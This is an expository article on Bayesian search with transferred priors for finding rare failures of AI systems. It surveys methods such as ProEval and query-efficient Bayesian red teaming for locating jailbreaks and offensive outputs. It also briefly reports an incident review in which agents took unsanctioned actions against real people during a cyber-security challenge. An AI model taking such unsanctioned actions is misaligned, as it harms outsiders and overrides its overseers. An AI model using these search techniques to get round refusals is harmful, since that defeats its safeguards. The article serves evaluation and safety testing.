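# Transferred priors in Bayesian search for rare AI failures

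## How a Bayesian search looks for rare failures

Bayesian search is a family of methods for finding the inputs on which an unknown function takes its highest values, when each evaluation of the function requires substantial resources. The user builds a statistical model of the function from the tests run so far, picks the next test with a formula computed from that model, runs the test and updates the model. Evaluators of AI systems use these methods to find failures. The function scores how badly a system behaves on a given input, and high scores correspond to the wrong answers, toxic replies or dangerous instructions that the evaluator wants to find before release. Every search starts from a prior, a description of what the evaluator expects before the first test. A transferred prior is one that the evaluator has estimated from earlier evaluations of other systems or other tasks, in the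 hope of needing fewer tests on the new one.

The target model is the AI system under test, and source runs are the earlier evaluation results. A test input x may be a prompt, an image or a whole task for an AI agent. The score function f(x) measures how badly the target model fails on x. The evaluator sets a threshold λ, and the failure region is the set of inputs with f(x) ≥ λ. Each evaluation of f requires a query to the target model, and often a human rater or a second model to judge the result, so the budget of T tests is usually far smaller than the pool of possible inputs.

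Scores can be binary or graded. As Longjohn, Wu and colleagues note in *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, evaluators of large language models (LLMs) often mark each output as pass or fail, refused or not refused, toxic or non-toxic, so f is always 0 or 1. Graded scores carry more information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a prompt's elicitation probability, the share of repeated samples in which it produces the unwanted behaviour. They found many prompts with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) that appeared not to work when tried once.

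### Why rare failures take so many tests

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw test inputs at random. If a share p of inputs makes the target model fail, N tests find N·p failures on average, and the first takes a mean of 1/p tests. Because waiting times have a long tail, the evaluator needs more tests, about 3/p, for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If one input in a thousand causes a failure, the first takes 1,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of finding one requires 2,995.

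Even very rare failures matter once a model is deployed. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Over a billion queries, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million rate would appear about a thousand times. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

Tests of AI agents take more resources than tests of single prompts, and fewer are run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed one such exercise in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge across seven models, with 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Suppose another behaviour appeared in none of the 122 runs. If the behaviour occurs in each run with probability p, the chance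 of not seeing it is (1−p)¹²², which stays above 5% for every p up to about 2.4%. A behaviour that occurs in about one of every 41 runs could therefore have gone unseen.

Even that bound is optimistic, because it pools the runs of seven models. According to AISI, 43 of the runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. By the same calculation, nine runs of one model without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

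Medical researchers meet this problem whenever a drug trial records no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at 3/n after no events in n trials, for n above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an expression that also allows other confidence levels. For 122 clean runs, the limit is 2.4% at 95% confidence and 3.7% at 99%. The guidance on systematic reviews also recommends considering how thorough the detection was, which applies directly to AI evaluation. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the 2.4% limit becomes almost 5%.

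Bayesian search is not the only alternative to random testing. In automated red teaming, a program writes prompts designed to provoke failures. This finds bad outputs quickly, but it moves away from any fixed distribution of inputs, so the probability of those failures remains unknown, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) object in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method samples prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the fraction that produce the most severe outputs, samples again within the region those prompts define, and repeats. The product of the fractions estimates the probability of the final, severe event. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in a thousand. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations for two graded behaviours, excessive length and repetition.

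Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from a small test set. They fit a straight line to its ten highest elicitation probabilities, after a transformation, and use the line to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse cases. The forecast estimates how high the highest probability among future queries is likely to be, but it doesn't identify the query that would produce it.

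Both methods need a severity measure that rises gradually, because they climb towards a failure, or extrapolate to it, from milder versions that have already appeared. Bayesian search instead assumes that similar inputs tend to fail together, so one test provides information about many untested inputs.

### A probability distribution over score functions

Gotovos, Casati and colleagues write in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) that mapping a function's high region from a few samples is "a hopeless endeavor" without any assumption about the function. The usual assumption is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Under a GP, the scores at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two functions define a GP. The mean function μ(x) gives the expected score at x before any test. The covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′) gives the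 covariance between the scores at x and x′, so k(x, x) is the prior variance at x.

The evaluator uses the kernel, k(x, x′), to specify which inputs they expect to fail together. A large positive value means that a failure at x makes a failure at x′ more likely, zero means that testing one gives no information about the other, and a negative value means that the target model tends to pass one where it fails the other. In a common type of kernel, the covariance falls with distance, for instance in proportion to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale that the evaluator sets. Text has no natural distance, so evaluators measure the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained neural network produces from text. An evaluator who uses this type of kernel assumes that inputs with similar wording or meaning tend to fail in similar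 ways.

Test results are also noisy, because the same prompt can draw a harmful reply on one try and a refusal on the next, and because judges make mistakes. The standard model is y = f(x) + ε, where y is the observed score and ε is normal noise with mean zero and variance s².

Let X be the list of inputs tested so far and y the list of their observed scores. The GP after t tests, called the posterior, is again a GP, with mean and variance

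μₜ(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K = k(X, X) + s²I is the matrix of covariances among the tested inputs with the noise variance added on its diagonal. In the first formula, y − μ(X) is the surprise: how far each result departed from what the prior predicted. The factor k(x, X) K⁻¹ passes that surprise on to the untested input x, in proportion to how closely x covaries with the tested inputs and with a discount for noise and for tests that duplicate one another. The second formula subtracts from the prior variance whatever the tests have settled.

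To see how the formulas behave, suppose three inputs each have prior mean 0.1 (one in ten expected to fail) and prior variance 0.09, and the noise variance is 0.01. Inputs A and B are two wordings of the same request, with covariance 0.072, a correlation of 0.8. Input C is about something else and has covariance zero with both. The evaluator tests A and it fails, with score 1. The posterior mean at B becomes 0.1 + (0.072/0.10) × 0.9, or about 0.75, and the standard deviation at B drops from 0.30 to about 0.20. The mean and standard deviation at C stay the same. If A had passed, with score 0, the mean at B would have dropped only from 0.1 to about 0.03, but its standard deviation would have dropped by the same amount.

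The failure thus shifts the estimate at B nine times as far as the pass does. In general the ratio is (1−μ)/μ, so at a prior failure rate of one in a thousand it is 999 to 1. We learn very little from passes about where rare failures are, although passes do slowly reduce uncertainty around the tested inputs. The variance formula does not contain y, and the rule below for estimating averages depends on this.

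A normal distribution is a poor description of scores that can only be 0 or 1. It assigns probability to values between and beyond them, and the posterior mean can be negative. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately accept this mismatch in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind framework for testing generative models with transferred priors. The textbook alternative passes a GP through a link function to produce probabilities, but the average score then has no closed-form posterior, and the approximations it requires introduce errors. When they tried a GP classifier of this type, it often did worse, although they consider the question open. In practice, μₜ(x) therefore works well for ranking inputs but less well as a calibrated probability of failure.

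### What the evaluator wants to find

In each round of the search, the evaluator uses the GP to compute μₜ and σₜ for every candidate input, chooses the next input with an acquisition rule (a formula based on μₜ and σₜ), tests that input on the target model, and updates the posterior. Only the acquisition rule changes with the purpose of the search. Evaluators can easily confuse three such purposes.

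A Bayesian search for failures can have one of three goals. The first is optimisation, which means finding the single worst failure, the input x⋆ at which the score f is greatest. The second is to find many distinct failures or map the whole failure region, which statisticians call level-set search. The third is to estimate an average, S = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx, where q(x) is the distribution of inputs that the evaluator cares about. Doing this with a GP is called Bayesian quadrature. S is the overall failure rate if scores are pass/fail, and the mean severity if they are graded. With graded scores, the failure rate at threshold λ is a separate quantity, the probability under q that f(x) reaches λ.

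Jones and colleagues distinguish three risk measures, which can differ widely. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance that one sample from each of the n prompts produces the behaviour at least once. If each of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the aggregate risk is 63%, but a search for the worst prompt would find a probability of only 0.01%, and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 50% would be zero.

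For optimisation, the best-known rule comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. They considered two simpler rules and found both wanting. Testing wherever σₜ is largest reduces uncertainty everywhere, including places where f is plainly low. Testing wherever μₜ is largest tends to get stuck near the first moderately high value. Their upper confidence bound rule adds the two:

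next x = the input that maximises μₜ(x) + β σₜ(x)

where β sets how many standard deviations of optimism to allow. (They write the multiplier as a square root, β½.) An input scores highly either because the model predicts a bad failure there or because it predicts very little there. In the three-input example with β = 2, after A has failed, B scores about 1.14 and C scores 0.70, so the evaluator tests B, the other wording of the same request. After a pass at A, B scores only 0.42 and the evaluator goes to C. For their guarantee, Srinivas and colleagues need a β that grows slowly with the number of tests and with the size of the pool. At the first test on a pool of 1,000 inputs it works out at about 4.4 standard deviations, if one tolerates a 10% chance that the guarantee fails.

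For level-set search, Huang and colleagues first keep only the inputs that could plausibly belong to the failure region, those with μₜ(x) + β σₜ(x) ≥ λ, and then test the one with the largest posterior variance. Setting β = 0 keeps inputs with at least an even chance of failing, and a negative β requires a higher chance. Choosing by variance moves the search away from failures it has already established. With λ = 0.5 and β = 2, after the failure at A, both B and C pass the filter, and the rule picks C because its variance is more than twice that of B. The upper confidence bound picked B from the same posterior. An evaluator looking for other kinds of failure has reason to prefer C, while one who suspects that the second wording is worse than the first would test B. At β = 0 only B remains a candidate, so the choice of β largely determines how far the search explores.

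Older level-set rules have a slightly different goal. Gotovos and colleagues wanted to label every point as above or below a threshold, for example to find the zones of a lake with too much algae. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each point and labels the point once the interval lies on one side of the threshold, within a chosen tolerance. It measures next where the label is most uncertain, so many of its measurements fall along the boundary of the region. They distinguish this from active search, which aims to collect as many members of one class as possible. An AI evaluator usually wants something between the two, with many failures of different kinds but without great precision about inputs that barely pass. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation Using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to that. Its rule picks the test that should most enlarge the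 region identified as above the threshold, again with a variance term to keep the search exploring.

For the average, the natural rule is to pick the test that most reduces the variance of the estimate of S. Over a pool of M inputs drawn from q, the estimate is the average of μₜ(x) over the pool, and its variance is the average of the posterior covariances over all pairs of inputs. Testing x reduces that variance by

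(average over the pool of k̃(xⱼ, x))² / (σₜ²(x) + s²)

where k̃ is the posterior covariance. The numerator rewards inputs that covary with many others. Compare an isolated input of variance 0.09 with one that has the same variance and a covariance of 0.045 with each of 20 untested neighbours. The sums in the numerator are 0.09 and 0.99, a ratio of 11, so a test of the well-connected input removes 121 times as much variance. And because the observed scores do not enter the formula, the evaluator can compute a whole batch of tests in advance and run them in parallel, as Huang and colleagues point out. The same property makes this rule a bad hunter. A startling failure at one input has no effect on where it looks next.

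### What regret measures, and what it leaves out

Theorists judge such searches by regret, the loss relative to somebody who knew f from the start. When the evaluator tests xₜ, the instantaneous regret is f(x⋆) − f(xₜ). Cumulative regret is the sum of these losses over all T tests. Simple regret is the gap between the worst failure that exists and the worst failure that the search has found:

simple regret = f(x⋆) − max f(xₜ), over the tests t = 1, …, T

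Papers use the term "simple regret" differently. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, call this quantity best-sample simple regret and reserve "simple regret" for the gap at the single input the algorithm finally returns as the maximiser. The two can differ when observations are noisy, because the input with the highest observed score may not have the highest true score.

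Simple regret can never exceed the average of the instantaneous regrets, because the best of T tests is at least as good as the average one. Srinivas and colleagues bound cumulative regret in terms of how much information T tests can give about f, then use this inequality to show that the search approaches the maximum. They also stress that the algorithm has no access to its own regret. This is a serious problem in failure search, because after a hundred tests that all pass, the evaluator cannot tell whether the search missed every failure or there were none to find.

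With pass/fail scores, simple regret shows only whether the search has found a failure. If at least one failing input exists, f(x⋆) = 1, so simple regret is 1 until the search tests its first failing input and 0 from then on. With these scores, cumulative regret is the number of passed tests, so a repeat of a known failure counts the same as a new one.

Suppose a pool contains 100 failing inputs in five unrelated groups of 20, each group caused by a different fault in the target model. In one search, the model passes the first 11 tests and fails test 12, and the search spends 19 more tests on the rest of that group. Another search also runs 31 tests but finds one failure in each of the five groups, and the model passes the other 26 tests. Both searches have a simple regret of zero. Cumulative regret here equals the number of passes, so the first search scores much better, with 11 against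 26, even though it missed four of the five faults. Missing them doesn't matter in optimisation theory, since someone who wants the maximum of a function has no further use for other places where the function is equally high.

Average error over the pool is not a useful measure of coverage, because a search that labels every input as safe misclassifies only the share p that fail. For a one-in-a-thousand failure, that is an error of 0.1%. Gotovos and colleagues instead use a worst-case criterion, under which a labelling is accurate only if no point is on the wrong side of the threshold by more than a set tolerance. A single missed failure can violate this criterion, so satisfying it takes many tests when failures are rare. Evaluators with small budgets tend to count distinct failures or the topics they span, and the result then depends on how "distinct" is defined.

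### What the search lacks at the start

The methods above rely on information in the posterior, but at the first test there is only the prior, which in ordinary practice contains almost none. Srinivas and colleagues, like most who write about GPs, set the prior mean to zero everywhere. In theory this loses no generality, because one can subtract a known mean from f before starting, but nobody knows the mean for a new AI system. With a flat mean and a standard kernel, which has the same variance at every input, the upper confidence bound is equal across the pool, so the first test is a random draw. As long as the tests pass, the rule then favours inputs far from those already tested, because only σₜ distinguishes one part of the pool from another.

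The level-set rule can do worse, for example when scores are pass/fail, the threshold is 0.5 and a flat prior matches a failure rate of one in a thousand. The prior then has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an untested input reaches the threshold only if β is at least 16. With any ordinary β, the set of plausible failures is empty, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between inputs until another method finds a failure.

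Similarity between inputs gives only limited help before the search finds its first failure. Imagine 10,000 inputs in 500 groups of 20, where the inputs in a group pass or fail together and exactly one group fails. The failure rate is 0.2%, so random testing needs 500 tests on average to find a failure. A search whose kernel captures the groups perfectly never tests the same group twice, so it needs about 250, half as many. After the first failure, the kernel immediately identifies the other 19, but an evaluator who can run only 50 tests has a one-in-ten chance of getting that far.

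The evaluator usually does not have that kernel either. Evaluators commonly estimate its settings during the search by choosing those that make the observed scores most probable. This method breaks down when every score so far is a pass. If the mean is zero and all scores are zero, the most probable setting is a kernel with zero variance, which describes a function that never departs from its mean. An evaluator who used that kernel would conclude that the target model has no failures. Wang and colleagues call the general difficulty a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" because choosing the prior requires data, and collecting the right data requires a correct prior. They note that searches that learn the prior as they go have little theoretical support and a mixed record in practice.

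They avoid this problem by estimating the prior before the search begins, using scores on other functions from the same distribution as f. In AI evaluation, those functions are the source runs. If other models have answered the same questions, their average score on each question gives a mean function that separates hard inputs from easy ones, and how their scores on different questions vary together gives a kernel. The remaining variation gives a noise level. Huang and colleagues say that a prior like this lets an evaluation skip the "cold-start phase". For rare failures, most of the early reduction in tests has to come from the mean function. In the pool of 500 groups, a mean function that places the failing group among its 25 highest reduces the average number of tests needed to find it from about 250 to 13, while one that places it among the 25 lowest raises the average to 488.

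## Learning a prior that extends to new test inputs

Averaging the source models' scores works only for inputs that those models have answered. A new benchmark, a new jailbreak or a red-teaming task for a new kind of agent has no earlier scores, so the prior has to come from the content of the input.

Huang and colleagues therefore describe test inputs in two ways. Score features are the source models' scores on an input, and prompt features are an embedding of its text or image. Any input that an embedding model can process has prompt features, so a prior built on them covers inputs that nobody has tested. But the evaluator has to assume that the embedding captures what makes models fail.

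The method comes from hyperparameter tuning, the search for good neural network training settings, such as the learning rate. *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) proposed HyperBO, which fits a GP to the results of earlier tuning tasks and uses it as the prior for the next task. In AI evaluation, prompts replace training settings and source models replace earlier tasks.

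### From a prompt to a mean and a kernel

In ProEval, an off-the-shelf embedding model first turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Huang and colleagues mostly use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers. They leave this model unchanged and train a small neural network, the encoder, to map the embedding to a second list of d numbers, ψ(x).

The encoder imitates score features. If d source models had answered x, the average of their d scores would be the prior mean, and the departures from that average would show which models found x unusually hard. For an untested input, the encoder's d outputs stand in for those scores:

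μ(x) = the average of the d numbers in ψ(x)

φ(x) = (ψ(x) − μ(x)) / √(d−1)

The kernel then depends on φ(x) alone. Suppose d is 3 and the encoder gives (0.9, 0.7, 0.8) for one prompt and (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) for another. The prior means are 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting each mean from its prompt's values leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0) for both, so the kernel does not distinguish between the prompts even though the first is far more likely to fail. An unexpected pass on the first prompt would therefore lower the estimate for the second as well.

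For the kernel, Huang and colleagues use a Matérn function, a common choice that allows rougher functions than the squared-distance formula given earlier. HyperBO uses this version:

k(x, x′) = v (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

where r is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), v is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. The correlation between two inputs is 0.52 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three. HyperBO has a similar but smaller design. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units produces the mean, and the kernel acts on the output of the last hidden layer.

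A Matérn covariance is never negative, so the first surprising pass can only lower the estimates for other inputs. Huang and colleagues found negative covariances between benchmark questions when they compared the scores of five language models, although with so few models some of these could be chance. A linear kernel, the product φ(x)·φ(x′), could represent negative covariances.

### Fitting the prior to the source runs

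Let θ stand for everything adjustable: the encoder's weights, v, ℓ and the noise variance s². There are N source runs, and run i has inputs Xᵢ with scores yᵢ. The evaluator picks the θ that makes the source scores most probable:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | Xᵢ, θ)

For a GP, each term in the sum has a closed form:

log p(yᵢ | Xᵢ, θ) = −½ [ eᵢᵀ Kᵢ⁻¹ eᵢ + log |Kᵢ| + Mᵢ log 2π ]

Here eᵢ = yᵢ − μ(Xᵢ) is the vector of differences between the observed values and the prior mean in run i, Kᵢ is the covariance matrix of the run's inputs with the noise variance added to the diagonal, and Mᵢ is the number of inputs. The term eᵢᵀ Kᵢ⁻¹ eᵢ penalises differences that are unlikely under the prior, and log |Kᵢ| penalises a prior that spreads its probability over too wide a range of outcomes. Wang and colleagues derive the objective from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much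 one probability distribution differs from another. Maximising the likelihood approximately minimises the divergence between the fitted GP and the unknown GP that is assumed to generate both the source functions and the new function.

The learned mean determines where the search begins. Several earlier transfer methods fixed the mean at zero and learned only the kernel, which gives no guidance for choosing the first test. *Meta-Learning Mean Functions for Gaussian Processes* (Fortuin, Strathmann and Rätsch, 2019) gives analytical and experimental evidence that learning the mean can help, and discusses the risk of overfitting it.

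The learned kernel determines how far one result generalises. Training moves two inputs closer together in the encoder's output if the source models' results tended to differ from the prior mean in the same direction on both. But the likelihood has a separate term for each run, so it contains direct evidence about a pair of inputs only if both occur in the same run. For example, to learn whether failures on a chemistry benchmark correlate with failures on a cyber-security one, an evaluator needs to enter each source model's results on both benchmarks as one run. If they enter the benchmarks as separate runs, any covariance between the two comes only from how the encoder happens to place them.

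The learned variance determines how long the search keeps exploring. In the simplest case, where inputs are uncorrelated, the best-fitting total variance v + s² equals the average squared difference between an outcome and its prior mean. With a flat mean and one failure in a thousand inputs, this again gives a standard deviation of about 0.03. An upper confidence bound with β = 2 then adds at most about 0.06 to the estimate for an untested input. If the learned means of two untested inputs differ by more than that, the evaluator tests the one with the higher mean first.

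This variance is also the same everywhere. The GP uses the source scores only to help choose θ, so a prompt unlike anything in the source runs gets the same prior variance v as one that fifteen source models have answered. The unfamiliar prompt's prior mean is whatever the encoder extrapolates. The encoder may map this prompt to nearly the same φ as a familiar one. If so, after a few passes on the familiar prompt, the GP would make confident predictions about both.

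During the search, HyperBO uses the target's scores to update the posterior through the usual formulas, but it does not refit the prior's parameters θ. Wang and colleagues made this choice to avoid using the same few results both to train the model and to compute its posterior. Keeping θ fixed also prevents the variance from collapsing after a run of passes.

Treating source runs as independent draws from one prior also reduces computation. Multi-task GPs, an older approach, model all source tasks and the target together, so their computation grows with the cube of the total number of results. For 16 source models with 1,500 prompts each, that means inverting a matrix with 24,000 rows. The likelihood above requires inverting 16 matrices with 1,500 rows each, which takes 1/256 of the computation. It also allows each source run to have its own inputs, which suits red-teaming logs.

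### How many source runs the fit needs

Wang and colleagues give an artificial example with only three source functions. Each source function had 200 observations spread across the whole input range, while the new function had three observations. They compared the transferred prior with an ordinary GP whose settings they estimated from those three observations alone. The ordinary GP fitted the three observations better, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.4 against 3.1 (lower is better). It did much worse on all 200 points of the new function, at 1,133 against −245 for the transferred prior and −285 for the true prior.

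Three functions were enough because the kernel depended only on distance, so every stretch of a function served as another example of how scores vary together. The inputs also lay on a line, which 200 points cover well. But a few thousand prompts cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional embedding space, so an evaluator should not expect three source models to be enough.

For the realistic tests of HyperBO, Wang and colleagues spent roughly 12,000 machine-days collecting about 50,000 results from 24 tuning tasks. For each test task, they learned the prior from subsets of the other 23. On average, HyperBO found good settings at least three times faster than the best competing method. These experiments had only four input dimensions and smooth, graded scores, so they are weak evidence about how HyperBO would perform in a search over prompts for rare failures.

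With few source runs, the main danger is learning a prior with too little variance. Suppose N source models have answered the same inputs, and the network that produces the mean is flexible enough to fit their average score at every input. The residuals then have, on average, only (N−1)/N of the true variance, or half with two models and 96% with 23. The problem is worse with red-teaming logs, because testers often send each prompt to one model once. With a single score per prompt, a flexible network can match every score exactly, leaving residuals of zero, so the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted variance shrinks to zero.

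Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, address the case of few tasks. They define a distribution over priors instead of selecting the single prior that best explains the source data. The distribution starts from a hyper-prior, which specifies which priors are plausible before anyone has seen source data, and shifts towards the priors that explain the source runs well. With few runs, the hyper-prior keeps most of its influence. They derived the method from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds how badly a learned rule can do on new cases, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy and uncertainty estimates for the time.

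A hyper-prior over network weights is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a typical weight implies about a jailbreak. A function-space version puts the penalty on predictions instead. The evaluator draws inputs from the whole input space, compares the learned prior at those inputs with a deliberately wide reference GP, and subtracts the divergence between the two from the objective. The likelihood outweighs this penalty near the source data, but nothing opposes it elsewhere, so the prior stays wide there. The kernel's variance must be able to differ between inputs, because with a single v, widening the prior at strange prompts would also widen it at familiar ones. The evaluator also needs a way to draw strange prompts, and the prior will be wide only in the directions the evaluator thought to sample.

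*MARS* (2022) treats the source tasks as draws from an unknown distribution over functions and learns a prior in function space. *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (2024) covers a learned GP mean and kernel for systems that must explore an unknown environment safely. In that setting, as in failure search, overly narrow uncertainty intervals do more harm than overly wide ones.

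### Ensembles and networks that predict the posterior

Feurer and colleagues, in *Practical Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2018), avoid a shared prior altogether. They fit a separate GP to each source task, fit another to the results so far on the new task, and predict with a weighted sum:

f̄(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

The ensemble's weighted sum of GPs is also a GP, so the usual acquisition rules still apply. Each GP's weight is the estimated probability that it is the best predictor in the ensemble, judged by how well it ranks the new task's results. Because the weights depend on these results, they can reduce the influence of a misleading source. The source GPs stay fixed during the search, and the method can start from a single source task.

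Ranking is a sensible criterion for tuning, where every result is a different number, but it works poorly for rare pass/fail failures. Until the target model fails a test, all its scores are equal and can't be ranked, so the weights carry no information about which source model resembles the target. Graded scores would solve this problem if they varied among the passes.

Unlike a pre-trained GP, each source GP in the ensemble is conditioned on its source scores. Far from its data, its mean returns to a constant and its variance rises to the prior variance. The ensemble can still be overconfident far from all the source data. If the component GPs are independent, the variance of their weighted sum is Σᵢ wᵢ² σᵢ²(x), so ten GPs with equal weights of 0.1 and the same prior variance give only a tenth of that variance there.

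*An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (January 2026) suggests that no weighting scheme is best on every benchmark. Ranking-based weights did best on three benchmarks, and weights from a regularised regression did best on six. Using the source data to choose the first tests generally beat choosing them at random, over a budget of 100 evaluations. Most of these benchmarks involve tuning conventional machine-learning models, so the same methods may not do best in searches for language-model failures.

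Another family of methods replaces the GP formulas with a neural network. During training, the network receives some of the inputs and scores from a task and predicts a probability distribution for each hidden score. After training on many tasks, it takes the results of the tests run so far on the target model and outputs a predictive distribution for any other input in one pass. Developers can choose an output suited to pass/fail scores, which removes the mismatch between binary results and a normal distribution.

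The network must learn both a prior and how to update it on evidence, so it needs many more tasks than a GP does. Developers can supply these tasks by simulating functions from a prior they have written down. The network then reproduces their assumptions, and source runs contribute only if they are included in the training. Also, no formula makes the network's uncertainty grow when a task is far from those it was trained on. A GP with a Matérn kernel returns to its prior variance away from tested inputs by construction, but a network does so only if it learned to during training.

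Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that applies this approach to language models. It uses neural processes, one type of network in this family, to learn patterns between prompts from earlier models and apply them to a new one. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose which prompts to test, and it predicts every missing score. Training a network to be accurate over all scores does little to make it accurate on rare failures, since they barely affect its average error.

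### Closeness in meaning and closeness in failure

All the methods that use prompt features depend on distances between inputs, and embedding models learn those distances from how people use language, not from how AI systems fail. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning can therefore have different outcomes. Jailbreaks are the clearest example, since rewording a request can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. SVAMP, one of the mathematics benchmarks in ProEval, varies the wording of problems because models that solve one version may fail another.

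Prompts with different meanings can also fail for the same reason. A model that fails to apply a condition stated early in a problem may do so whether the question is about rugs, ages or quiz scores. Huang and colleagues use this to generate new tests by giving a language model examples of likely failures and asking it to apply the pattern to an unrelated topic. An embedding that mostly encodes topic would place the original and new prompts far apart, so the kernel would assign them low similarity even though they share a cause of failure.

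Training the encoder can correct some of these distances, but only where the source runs contain evidence. The likelihood favours separating two wordings if source models passed one and failed the other, but not if every source model passed both.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of embedding model matters. Without training an encoder, they used 50 tests to estimate the failure rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They measured error as the absolute difference between the estimated and true failure rates.

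| Embedding model | Dimensions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| gemini_embedding_001 | 3,072 | 0.0425 |
| text_embedding_3_large | 3,072 | 0.0654 |
| text_embedding_3_small | 1,536 | 0.0834 |
| all_minilm_l6_v2 | 384 | 0.0900 |

They read this as a trend towards lower error with larger embeddings. But size cannot fully explain the results, because the two models with 3,072 dimensions differ in error by 0.023, almost as much as the second model differs from the smallest. In a separate experiment, about 17% of randomly drawn StrategyQA questions made this target model fail. At that rate, a failure rate estimated from 50 random tests has an expected error of about 0.043, so the best embedding model only matched random testing and the other three did worse. These results cover one target model on one benchmark and concern the average failure rate rather than the location of failures, but they give little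 support to the idea that closeness in meaning is enough.

A harder case is a benchmark with no source scores. With a budget of 1% of each benchmark, or 7 to 20 tests, Huang and colleagues report that untrained prompt features beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the trained encoder did so on only four. Random sampling had the lowest average error across the nine benchmarks, at 0.067, compared with 0.071 for untrained features and 0.073 for the trained encoder. When the benchmark had source scores and only the target model was new, score features had an error of 0.019.

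The untrained version used a constant prior mean of 0.5, so almost nothing in it came from the source runs. The trained encoder is therefore the real test of transfer to new inputs. It showed no overall advantage here, and training it brought no consistent gain in failure discovery either. The evidence is limited, because each prompt-feature result is a single run, while the random baseline is an average of five. Still, ProEval's large savings on familiar benchmarks do not imply similar savings on new ones.

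One possible remedy is to embed what the target model does with a prompt as well as the prompt. Huang and colleagues combined the embedding of each question with an embedding of the target's written reasoning. The error fell on six of seven benchmarks, including StrategyQA (from 0.128 to 0.071) and ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations labelled for toxicity (from 0.125 to 0.001). It rose on MMLU's law questions, from 0.080 to 0.104. Joining the two texts before embedding them did worse, with a higher error on four of the seven. Reasoning could well reveal a shared cause of failure that isn't apparent from the questions. However, the evaluator needs the target's reasoning on every candidate input, so this method avoids judging every answer but still requires generating them all.

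Huang and colleagues also tried transfer from text to images. They learned a prior from DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety by people, and applied it to DIVE, a set of generated images with safety ratings. The AI models acted as safety raters, and the score recorded where they disagreed with people. With 15 tests, the transferred prior reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.055. They call the experiment preliminary. In their main experiments, random sampling with the same number of DIVE tests had a standard deviation of 0.078 across five runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so chance could produce a difference of this size. The result also does not show whether the improvement came from the prior's mean or its kernel. If models disagree with human raters about equally often on text and on images, a good guess at the overall rate would reduce the error even if the prior contained no information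 about which images cause disagreement.

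## Measured gains on language models

Judging what source runs add to a Bayesian search requires a baseline without them. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful one. Its method searches for inputs that make chatbots and image generators produce offensive output, starting from scratch on each system. Huang and colleagues' ProEval provides evidence on a search that uses source runs.

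### Bayesian red teaming without source runs

In each search, Lee and colleagues drew from a fixed pool of 63,000 to one million candidate inputs. Some pools contained lines from dialogue datasets. For others, they prompted a language model to list questions to ask someone. They tested three open chatbots (BlenderBot-3B, GODEL-large and DialoGPT-large), OpenAI's GPT-3, two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A classifier scored every output from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counted as a failure.

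The GP uses a Matérn kernel on sentence embeddings. Each run starts with 50 random inputs and continues in batches of 10, with the GP's settings refitted before each batch. The budget was 20,000 queries for the open chatbots, 10,000 for GPT-3 and 5,000 for the rest. In the pool with the fewest failures, where 0.8% of inputs drew an offensive reply from BlenderBot, 50 random inputs have a one-in-three chance of including a failure. The search can still make progress without one because the classifier's scores are graded, so some safe replies score closer to the threshold than others.

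To keep the search from repeating itself, Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty for repetitive wording:

L(x) = f(x) − λ g(x)

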